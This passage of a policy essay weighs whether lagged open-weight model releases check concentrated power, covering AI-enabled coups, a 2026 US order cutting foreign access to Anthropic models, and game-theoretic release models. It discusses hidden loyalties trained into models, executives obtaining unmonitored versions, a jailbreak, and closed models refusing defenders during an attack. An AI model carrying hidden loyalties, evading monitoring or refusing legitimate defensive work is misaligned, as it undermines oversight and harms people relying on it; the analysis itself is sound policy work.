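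Hugging Face's experience largely fits their conclusion, since the company needed its own machines and skilled staff as well as GLM-5.2. But without the model's weights, the same staff using the same machines would have taken much longer to find out what the agents had done.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most estimates of how far open models trail compare them with models that the public can use. Somebody planning to seize power from inside a developer could also use the company's unreleased models. The OpenAI model that took part in the July attack was unreleased, as were the versions of Claude that Anthropic used to obtain its results on lattice cryptography. Some other models are available only to a few selected organisations, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

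Davidson and colleagues give older examples that suggest how long the delay between developing and releasing a model can be. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it when their report came out the following April. If open models trail the public frontier by four months, and a company's best model is three months ahead of that frontier, the full lag is seven months. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every four months, the company's model could handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the open model could, compared with twice as long for a four-month lag.

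Access inside the company could narrow as well. Developers now need many researchers, who use the latest models and would probably notice if a leader did something alarming with them. Davidson and colleagues fear that if AI took over the research, only a few senior people might still have access. An executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, perhaps arguing that it would save time. Outsiders might then compare their open model with the company's public one, unaware that a much better system existed.

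### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could matter far more if AI took over AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. That is roughly the progress made between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At one doubling every four months, three years amounts to nine doublings, or a factor of 512. A rival four months behind would be starting its own automated research as the leader completed those three years of progress.

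On this estimate, progress that fast is possible but less likely than not, even once AI can do all the research. Followers might also speed up once an open model was good enough to automate their work, but they would start later and usually with fewer chips. If the leader's progress then slowed, followers could eventually catch up, but the leader might already have used its advantage.

A leader would still have to turn a better model into control of a country before the lead ran out. Building weapons and factories takes time, even with excellent designs. In the AXRP interview, Davidson also doubts that an AI company could easily plant a hidden loyalty throughout a large, complicated military whose own experts would be looking for sabotage. Trailing models might help people check designs and secure networks while the leader was preparing. But if the leader had secretly gained three years'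 worth of progress, those checks probably wouldn't catch much.

### What a partial counterweight is worth

Open models can be useful if they make a seizure of power less likely to succeed, even if they can't defeat a leader outright. Davidson guesses that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He thinks of a coup as several uncertain steps that would all have to succeed. Suppose there are two steps, each with a 40% chance, so that the whole attempt has a 16% chance. If open models helped defenders reduce one of those chances to 30%, the total would fall to 12%, a reduction of a quarter.

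Small obstacles may matter more than this arithmetic implies. Davidson and colleagues think many powerful people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. Downloaded weights are also unusually hard to remove, which is an advantage here, although it makes a release dangerous when criminals get the model. A leader can dismiss auditors or close an API, but would have to find and seize every copy of an open model.

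People plotting a coup can download open weights too. A closed model might refuse to help them, and Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for such help. An open model offers neither safeguard once a user has retrained it. A plotter limited to a trailing open model would not have exclusive access to it, and might face a government with better AI. The greater danger is a faction that already commands soldiers or officials and needs only a competent, obedient model to replace the people who would refuse to take part.

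How much an open model adds also depends on who else has good AI. Davidson thinks two separate companies could provide much of the protection, because each could audit the other's systems for hidden loyalties. When several closed developers are at a similar level, a trailing open model adds modest protection. If a government merged those developers into one project, the open model might be the only independent AI that outsiders had. But Davidson and colleagues warn that such a project could gain a lead of many years, which would leave the open model too far behind to offer much protection.

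## Whether open weights check the power of states

A government already in power can use AI to dominate people without staging a coup. Open models might restrain it in its dealings with its own citizens, with foreigners who rely on its companies' models, or with rival states. The same release can weaken a government in one of these relationships and strengthen it in another. The clearest evidence concerns foreigners, because in June 2026 the US government showed it could cut them off from a leading model overnight.

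### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no good way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everybody but kept its other models online.

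The Commerce Department has confirmed the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about it at a House committee hearing in July. The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one went out without review by other agencies. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that US export controls had until then covered the chips and tools behind AI, not foreigners' access to the models.

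Officials feared a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it knew of amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself.

The department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, as Bloomberg's Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Users began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after losing it. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted set of American organisations, which is probably why S&P Global calls the reversal partial. But Anthropic had never released Mythos 5 widely, so it is hard to tell how much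 of the remaining restriction came from the government.

The government kept a good deal of influence after it lifted the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

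### What an older model would have preserved

In this case, a downloaded model several months behind would have made little difference, because most customers had lost very little. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, and a customer in Paris could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening or use one of OpenAI's models.

An open model would have mattered much more if the order had covered every leading American model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office in Brussels gets €1,000 worth of work a day from the best American model, €960 from the second best and €800 from an open model on its own server. If it loses access to only the best model for nineteen days, it switches to the second best and loses €760 worth of work in total, with or without the open model. If it loses access to all the American models for that long, it loses €19,000 without the open model and €3,800 with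 it.

The office would need to run the open model on machines outside Washington's reach. If it used Kimi K3 through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, it would still depend on an American company. It would also need chips, which are mostly designed by American companies, though a server it already owned would keep working.

Even a running open model would not have been enough for some users. A European bank that wanted Mythos 5 to search its software for serious flaws still could not get it in July, when vetted American organisations could. Kimi K3, the best open model that month, could not complete the hardest exploitation levels of the Chrome benchmark. Step 1 of the objection is about right for that bank, but it is wrong for an office that mostly translates documents.

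Open models might also protect foreign users by making a government reluctant to cut off their access. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, cites as a precedent the Trump administration's 2025 decision to relax controls on selling Nvidia chips to China. The administration reasoned that restricting sales would only give the market to Huawei. An official who applied the same reasoning to AI models would conclude that every day of a shutdown sends customers to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

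That did not prevent the June order, although customers could already choose from many Chinese open models. Reiners regards the order as a knee-jerk response to the alleged jailbreak, and thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown because Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, cites reporting that officials chose the rule on foreign nationals because it was a quick, legal way to force a wider pause. If officials were reacting to a security scare, they may not have thought much about losing customers. That risk is more likely to restrain a government that deliberately uses access as a bargaining tool.

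### Insurance for countries without a frontier developer

European officials took the order as a warning. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners." He called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission concedes in the plan that most frontier capabilities come from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

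Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration for Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that Viola's main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, and that he did not get one. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Reiners says US controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

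Other Europeans want Europe to build its own frontier models. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes European leaders as united in calling for this. Researchers quoted by The Decoder were more divided. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

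A contract can cover the newest model, while a downloaded copy will be some months out of date. But a contract with Anthropic would have been no use on 12 June, since the company had to obey its own government. A promise from Washington would be more useful, though a future administration might break it. An open model protects against that. A country could reasonably want both, and the open model is much cheaper because somebody else has paid to train it.

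This insurance weakens unless newer open-weight models replace the old ones. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights, and argued that Europe needs several developers of its own. Mistral has since published Large 4, which helps. But Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity that any new developer would need.

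Chinese models are the obvious alternative. Reiners thinks the appeal of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi "may prove irresistible" to Europeans, even though the EU now classifies China as a systemic rival. A ministry that downloads one of these models does not depend on Beijing the way a Claude subscriber depends on Washington. The Chinese government cannot switch off the ministry's copy or read the ministry's questions. But it could stop the next release, and the ministry would have to trust that nobody had trained a hidden loyalty into the current model.

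Many European companies seem less worried than their governments. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says most businesses currently put adopting AI and raising productivity ahead of full sovereignty. If so, few of them will have paid to install and test an open model before they need it. They could still leave their current provider, but doing so could take weeks.

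### Citizens, police and soldiers

The case for open models as a defence against one's own government rests mainly on privacy. People who use a closed model leave records with its developer. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from Fable 5's customers for thirty days to investigate jailbreaks. A government with the necessary legal powers could demand the records or order the company to close an account. Someone running a model on a laptop leaves no such records, and nobody can cut off the model remotely.

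Emergency powers would also be harder to enforce against downloaded models than against hosted ones. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Officials could order a company to shut down a model on its own servers. They could also ban people from running a downloaded model, but to enforce the ban they would have to find the copies. That difficulty would help both dissidents and ransomware gangs.

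The police and the army can also download open weights, and the developer cannot restrict how they use them. The developer of a closed model can at least try. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. In March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results so far.

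Anthropic's refusal was a limited check, because the Pentagon could punish the company and look for a more obliging supplier. But the refusal made the disagreement public, so courts and voters could consider it. If a police force ran Kimi K3 on its own machines to sort through private messages, Moonshot would have no chance to object and might never find out.

Keeping open models several months behind the frontier does not change this balance much. Mass surveillance involves a lot of transcribing calls, sorting messages and matching names, which does not require the newest model. Dissidents also have fairly ordinary needs, such as translation, drafting and advice they can ask for in private. The main difference is scale, because a security service with a thousand servers can read a whole city's messages and a dissident with a laptop can protect only one person.

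Who gains from a release depends on what AI the government can already get. The Chinese government can presumably get what it wants from Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, so a public release gives its police little and gives citizens a model they can use in private. A small dictatorship with no AI industry would gain more. American companies might refuse to serve its security ministry, or the US government might forbid them to, and the ministry could use an open model instead. Its citizens would also gain something, but they are less likely to own the hardware to run it.

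In a dictatorship without good AI of its own, open weights could easily help the government more than its opponents. Where the rulers already have good AI, releasing the weights is more likely to help citizens, though private advice from a model is a modest defence against a state that controls the police.

### A model trained in secret

The debate about open weights largely misses Dario Amodei's main fear, an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States has. In his July statement for Anthropic, he warns that such a government could gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people more deeply than before. It might use secretly trained models in drones and for surveillance, and he calls it "irrelevant" whether such a government publishes its models.

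The argument is that military power comes from having better AI than an opponent, so a government with a decisive model has a strong reason to keep it secret. Any model the public can download will be weaker. Banning Chinese open models would therefore not affect a secret Chinese model, and publishing American open models would not offset it.

Amodei would instead limit China's access to American chips. He argues that without them, China has too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States, so he wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on smuggling. He thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but not level with it.

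He seems to be right about warfare. An air force gains little from a good model if the other side has a better one. But public weights somewhat affect the danger, because they show other governments roughly what a country's developers can do. Anyone could test Kimi K3 after Moonshot published it, and officials in Washington had to reconsider how far ahead the United States was. China might have a better model in secret, but foreign governments would be even less sure of its abilities if its companies published nothing.

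A harder problem for Amodei is that his remedy is meant to keep the United States ahead, which governments such as Germany's or India's would also see as a concentration of power. He could reply that such power is safer with a democracy than with a dictatorship. Anthropic's own experience gives that reply mixed support. The company could challenge the Pentagon in court, but a private letter was enough to cut off every foreign ally from its best models at once.

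Supporters of open weights argue that strong public models keep any one country from having a monopoly. Chinese President Xi Jinping argued in July that China's more open approach offers a fairer alternative to closed American models, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies warned in a statement that blanket restrictions on open frontier models risk "concentrating power, dependence and vulnerability in a few closed providers", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*. Xi, like Nvidia, has a clear interest in the argument. GZERO Media notes that Beijing could gain influence abroad as more countries build on Chinese models.

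Their argument is still partly right. Once people everywhere can download Kimi K3, neither Washington nor Beijing can decide who has AI of that quality. A hospital in Nairobi that needs help with patient records benefits. But the release ends a monopoly only on that level of ability, not on the better models that either country keeps back, which are the ones Amodei fears.

### Washington's response to Kimi K3

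Two governments largely determine whether other countries can download strong open models. The US government was tested when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July.

In the week between, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that did so, Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. GZERO Media reported that the White House was considering putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence. Moonshot denied the accusation, and Beijing said it would retaliate against any penalties.

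A government can also discourage the use of open models without banning them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former adviser to President Trump, suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open weights. In his example, the Federal Reserve would publish a bulletin about possible backdoors in Chinese models, and banks would avoid them. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable". Ball later said he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation.

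The administration then took the opposite approach. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary programme in which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasises the exemption for Chinese developers, while Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) emphasises the one for American developers. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exemption holds "at least for now", and Xinhua reports that open models might face review later if their abilities jump. All three accounts rely on unnamed people, and the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

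As those people described it, the August framework provides for tests of closed models but not open ones, although only closed models can be withdrawn if something goes wrong. A voluntary American programme could not have done much about Moonshot, but it could have covered American open models, for which Amodei had wanted mandatory tests. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach by arguing that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

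Congress has considered promoting American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced on 27 August according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to support their adoption. The department would also publish comparisons of their cost, use and performance with those of models from "foreign adversary" countries, according to the office of Congressman Gabe Evans, the bill's sponsor. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved the bill. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, criticizes the bill for double standards because it would also require regular public warnings about foreign models, though these warnings would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3.

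The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November may weaken the supply of open models more than any of these measures. It restricts Chinese developers' use of rented computing power abroad, which could delay Moonshot's next flagship by months. Amodei would see this as a reasonable way to slow a dangerous rival. But for a European government that was counting on these models as a safeguard against US power, the rule means that Washington can slow their development.

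### What Beijing might do

Other countries are even more exposed to a change of mind in China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from October 2026, calls Chinese developers the global default for open weights. Global Times reports that open models handled 62% of tokens on a developer gateway run by the company Vercel on 22 August, and 54% three days later. Several Chinese models accounted for most of the growth. A share that moves eight points in three days is a poor measure of the world market, but the growth fits other evidence from the summer.

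Publishing weights suits Chinese companies while they trail the leading American ones. GZERO Media explains that American chip controls pushed them to build models cheaply, and that publishing the weights lets developers around the world help improve them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that this is particularly useful to a company trying to catch or displace an incumbent. If Moonshot overtook Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have more to gain by charging for access and less need for outside help. Chinese companies may therefore be least likely to publish the weights of models at the very frontier, which are the ones that would best fulfill the hopes of open-weight defenders.

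Beijing might also stop releases because it considers them dangerous. Ball wrote in July that he was "personally surprised" the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish models this good, given the risks. But this is a rival's guess about Chinese policy, and the government publicly favors openness. Xi has praised it, Global Times insists that China has long pursued it, and Moonshot was able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Still, none of this binds Beijing, and Bostrom's doubt about developers who promise to share AI while keeping the option to close it applies to governments too.

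If Chinese releases stopped tomorrow, other countries would feel the loss only gradually. In early December, Ergo, the best American open model, was roughly three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so users might wait about that long for an American open model to match what they already had. After that, they would depend on Amazon and a few others to keep publishing models, and on the US government to allow it. The government stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners in June, and it might well try to stop Amazon from giving them an equally capable model.

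Open weights therefore protect other countries best while the United States and China compete to supply them. Amodei hopes the two governments can reach a narrow agreement on biological weapons, which could save many lives. But a broader agreement that let them jointly decide which models anyone may publish would leave other countries with very little protection against either government.

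## When the two peaks coincide, and what follows

An open model several months old can keep a foreign office working through a cut-off, but it can't match a secret military system. Whether a delayed release is worth making depends on how much of its check on power and how much of its harm remain after the delay. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows how the two combine.

### Two curves

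Let *g* be the lag in months between the frontier and a released model. Let *V* be the value of the check on power if the lag is zero, and *M* the harm if the lag is zero, both in the same units. Each counts only what the release adds to what people already have. Suppose the check halves with every *h* months of lag and the harm halves with every *d* months. Then

net value = *V* × 2^(−*g*/*h*) − *M* × 2^(−*g*/*d*)

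Benefit and harm are both largest when *g* is zero, so step 3 of the objection, that they peak together, always holds here. The difference between them can still peak at another value of *g*.

If *V* = 10 and *M* = 8, a frontier release has a net value of 2. If the check halves every 12 months and the harm every 3, a three-month lag removes half the harm but only a sixth of the check. Net value rises to about 5.1 at a lag of 6.7 months, then falls slowly because there is little harm left to avoid. If the check instead halves every 3 months and the harm every 12, a three-month lag reduces net value to about −1.7, and the release does more harm than good at any lag longer than about six weeks.

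| Lag | Harm fades faster (*h* = 12, *d* = 3) | Both fade equally (*h* = *d* = 6) | Check fades faster (*h* = 3, *d* = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| 6 months | 5.1 | 1.0 | −3.2 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 0.5 | −3.4 |
| 24 months | 2.5 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

If delaying an open-weight release until the model trails the frontier reduces its harm and its value as a check on concentrated power by the same proportion, the delay makes the net effect smaller but doesn't change whether that effect is good or bad. This would happen if both depended only on the length of task a model can handle.

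Step 4, that a release far enough behind to be safe is too far behind to matter, holds only if the check fades faster than the harm. Even then, developers should not necessarily keep their models closed. With *V* = 10 and *M* = 8, releasing at the frontier is best, because it is worth 2 and never releasing is worth 0. If *M* were 16, never releasing would be best. Ben Brooks wants frontier models open, and Asawa and Gonzalez think regulators would not accept that. They can agree about how fast the check fades and still disagree about whether *V* or *M* is larger.

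When the harm fades faster, the best lag is

*g* = log₂(*Mh* ÷ *Vd*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*h*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose *h* is 12 and *d* is 3, but frontier harm is 16 instead of 8. An immediate release would then be worth −6, while one almost eleven months behind would be worth about 4. Somebody can therefore think that publishing a frontier model would be terrible and still want the same model published a year later.

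The smooth curves are a simplification. If a defence takes three years to build and does nothing until it is finished, the harm stays level for three years and then drops, so delaying release by six months would gain nothing.

### Which checks last

The evidence on markets, coups and states allows a rough guess at which checks survive a lag of several months.

| Check on power | As the lag grows | Reason |
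|---|---|---|
| Lower prices for routine work | Fades slowly | An older model can still read an invoice |
| Lower prices for trading, lawsuits and drug design | Fades quickly | Better models keep adding value |
| Freedom to keep a model after its supplier withdraws it | Fades slowly | The copy only has to do the customer's own task |
| Private advice, investigations and analysis of attacks | Fades slowly | Most of this work does not need the newest model |
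| Insurance against losing every leading American model | Fades slowly | An older model is much better than none |
| Ending a plotter's exclusive access to strong AI | Fades quickly | The plotter keeps an advantage as large as the gap |
| Balance between rival armies | Fades quickly | Each side needs AI as good as the other's |

Harms vary just as much in how quickly they fade. Harm from self-copying models fades fairly quickly, as does harm from hacking where people install patches. Harm from biological attacks and broken encryption fades slowly because defences take years. Delaying release does almost nothing to reduce harm from sexual images of real people or from police forces sorting private messages.

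A developer can't release a model's ability to read invoices without also releasing its ability to hack, so one release has several curves for check and several for harm. Delaying the release raises its net value when the delay removes more harm than check. Suppose, for simplicity, that over a year the slow-fading parts of each stay the same and the fast-fading parts vanish. If 7 of the 10 units of check and 2 of the 8 units of harm last, waiting a year raises the net value from 2 to 5. If only 3 units of check and 6 units of harm last, waiting lowers it from 2 to −3.

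Nobody has measured these shares. Still, a lag of several months looks well worth it for a model whose main danger is hacking, because the model would keep most of its value for routine work, continuity and private use. But if a model really helped people make biological weapons, the lag would remove little of the danger. The choice would then depend on whether the lasting check on power was worth more than the lasting harm, and a few more months of lag would hardly affect the answer.

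Step 4 is strongest when the feared use of concentrated power is a coup or a war and the danger from releasing the model is biological. That case is serious, but people usually state the objection more broadly.

### When the frontier keeps rising

*M* will rise above 8 if frontier models become more dangerous. With a check that halves every 12 months of lag and harm that halves every 3, each doubling of *M* lengthens the best lag by four months. If *M* doubled every three months, the best lag would grow by four months every three months. The ideal open model would then become weaker over time, and since nobody can recall the stronger open models already released, the practical advice would be to stop releasing them.

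But the value of the check may rise too. A monopoly on AI that could replace an army would give a company far more power over people than a monopoly on the chatbots of 2023 would have. The best lag depends on the ratio of *M* to *V*. If both double, the best lag stays at 6.7 months, though a mistake does more harm. A longer lag is therefore justified only if the danger from release is growing faster than the danger from monopoly.

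Faster AI research would favour the objection in another way. If the leaders' models began improving twice as fast, each month of delay would weaken the check more than before. Factories would still need about as long to make vaccines, at least at first, so a month's delay would help those defences no more than before.

### Who would get the model anyway

The two curves lump together everyone who might misuse a release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates three groups:

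- sophisticated adversaries, who can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries,
- opportunists, who mostly use whatever is public,
- defenders, meaning many separate organisations and software maintainers, often short of money.

In Commey's model, if a developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group finds one at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

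The chance that a group already has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the model at the start raises that chance to 1. If the model is worth *q* to the group, publication therefore adds an expected

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to what the group would have had after *t* years. After one year this is about 0.39*q* for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders. For opportunists, who Commey suggests may have almost no other route, it is nearly *q*.

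So withholding a model can hurt defenders more than it hurts the attackers a government fears most. But opportunists gain more from release than either group, so this isn't an argument for release. The comparison also assumes that the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. In his main example, Commey makes it somewhat more useful to attackers, and the figures become nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.47.

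The assumption about opportunists depends on what other developers do. Open models have recently trailed the frontier by around six months on general ability. If opportunists had to wait six months on average to download an equivalent model, their rate would be 2 a year, and after one year publication would have added only about 0.14*q*. A company that keeps its model private while its rivals publish theirs does not delay opportunists for long. A rule that bound every developer, including Chinese ones, could delay them for years.

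### What reverses the ranking

Commey gives several conditions under which the comparison between attackers and defenders, or the choice of policy, turns around:

- *Defenders find substitutes faster.* If defenders' rate is 1.5 a year and sophisticated adversaries' is 0.2, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries after one year.
- *The model is much better for attack.* Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Publication can still add slightly more to the adversaries.
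- *Opportunists do a lot of damage, or the release causes large losses that nobody can undo.* Controlled access can then be better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.
- *Openness brings large benefits.* Publication can then be better even if those adversaries would wait a long time.

Between these extremes, a simplified version has a single threshold. If sophisticated adversaries would find substitutes faster than this rate, publication is better, and if they would find them more slowly, control is better:

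λ* = ρθ ÷ (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate, which makes later effects count for less, and Commey sets it at 0.35. θ is how much worse publication would be than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they could do if they had the model from the start. If θ were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.525 a year, so publication would be better if adversaries could expect a substitute within about 1.9 years. The threshold exists only when θ is between 0 and 1.

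Commey also compares four policies in a fuller version, where a large advantage for attackers does disproportionate harm. The best in his main example is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, during which selected defenders have the model before everyone else. It scores −1.067, compared with −1.112 for immediate release with default safeguards, −1.459 for controlled access, and −1.955 for immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey warns against reading the window's length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

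The safeguarded release does better than the minimally restricted one, even though sophisticated users can remove the safeguards. In the example, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. When he widened the ranges of the inputs, safeguarded weights came first in 33.4%, only slightly ahead of controlled access at 32.3%. Controlled access did much better when opportunistic misuse was high, coming first in 38.2% of the combinations in the highest quarter of that range, compared with 2.5% in the lowest.

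A window before public release protects people only if defenders finish using the model before the release and before attackers get a substitute. Under Commey's formula and main rates, one representative defender with a four-month window would finish in time about half the time. If attackers took three months on average to find a substitute and defenders took two years, a defender with a one-year window would finish in time in only 11% of cases. So an open model's lag may give defenders much less time than its length suggests.

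### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to examine more closely how a head start works in computer security. A company with a new model chooses how many weeks defenders may use it before attackers can, or it can give the model to both at once or to neither. The two sides then race over a few software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw. Most of these steps may fail in any given week, and a better model raises the chance of success.

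A better model hardly helped defenders unless attackers had a weaker one. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders' welfare only changed from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw.) When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, welfare improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

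The average times implied by Landolt and colleagues' weekly success rates show why. With GPT-4o, an attacker would need about 39 weeks to produce a working exploit, and a defender about 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker would need about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. If the defender had Mythos Preview but the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the attacker would need about 12 weeks, so the defender would usually ship the patch first.

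Landolt and colleagues attribute the attackers' edge to defenders having more steps to complete. This seems to be only part of the reason, because in their estimates the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose 6.5-fold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rose about 3.4-fold. A model that improved mainly at patching could help defenders even if everyone had it.

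These rates are estimates rather than observations. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark results and other evidence, then asked it to estimate the rates as each of five security experts. When they varied the estimates in proportion to the disagreement among the five, a head start for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. One model played all five experts, so they probably share many of the same mistakes, which makes this result less reassuring. The amount of welfare lost to delay is also a guess. With the value they chose, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which improves welfare by 3.48 compared with giving both sides the model at once.

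Twenty-four weeks, or five and a half months, is about as long as open models have recently trailed closed ones. But that lag may not give defenders what they need, because attackers in the game have no access to the new model during the head start, whereas a company that sells access to the public has to tell attackers from defenders. In the attack on Hugging Face, closed models refused to help the defenders, while OpenAI's agents had an unreleased model.

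### When the leader is the threat

Neither Commey nor Landolt and colleagues make the concentration of power depend on how late a model is released. Commey counts competition as one of several benefits in a fixed yearly sum. After release, a model published 20 months late brings the same yearly sum as one published immediately. He subtracts a small penalty for delay but does not treat the older model as a weaker check on power. He includes political capture of a controlled system in a one-time cost, which he sets to zero in his main example and varies in his wider tests.

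These choices could easily change the result. The 1.72-year window is better than immediate safeguarded release by only 0.045. It would lose that advantage if the delay reduced the later yearly benefit by more than about 8%, or if the one-time cost of controlled access were above about 0.1 (Commey's wider tests include values as high as 0.90). A shorter window might still be better than immediate release in either case. But an analyst who cared mainly about concentrated power would have to estimate the quantities that the main example fixes or leaves out.

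Landolt and colleagues model a game in which the company wants to help defenders, dislikes delay, and has no rivals or political ambitions. They leave competition between developers to future work.

Their main finding is that defenders are safer when they have a stronger model than attackers. But if the group with the stronger model is a company planning to seize power, everyone else is less safe for the same reason. A policy that gives selected defenders a six-month lead also gives the company, and whoever else is on the list, a six-month lead over the public. Whether that lead protects people depends on who gets it and whether anyone can stop them from misusing it.

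Two safety curves would therefore be more accurate than one. A lead lowers *M* when trustworthy defenders hold it, but raises the need for the check when an untrustworthy leader does. Nobody has put both effects into one model and fitted it to data.

### Why developers release late

The two-curve model assumes a wise planner can set the lag. In practice, developers decide whether to publish, mostly for their own reasons. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models that decision as a race in which each team cares only about its position relative to its strongest rival.

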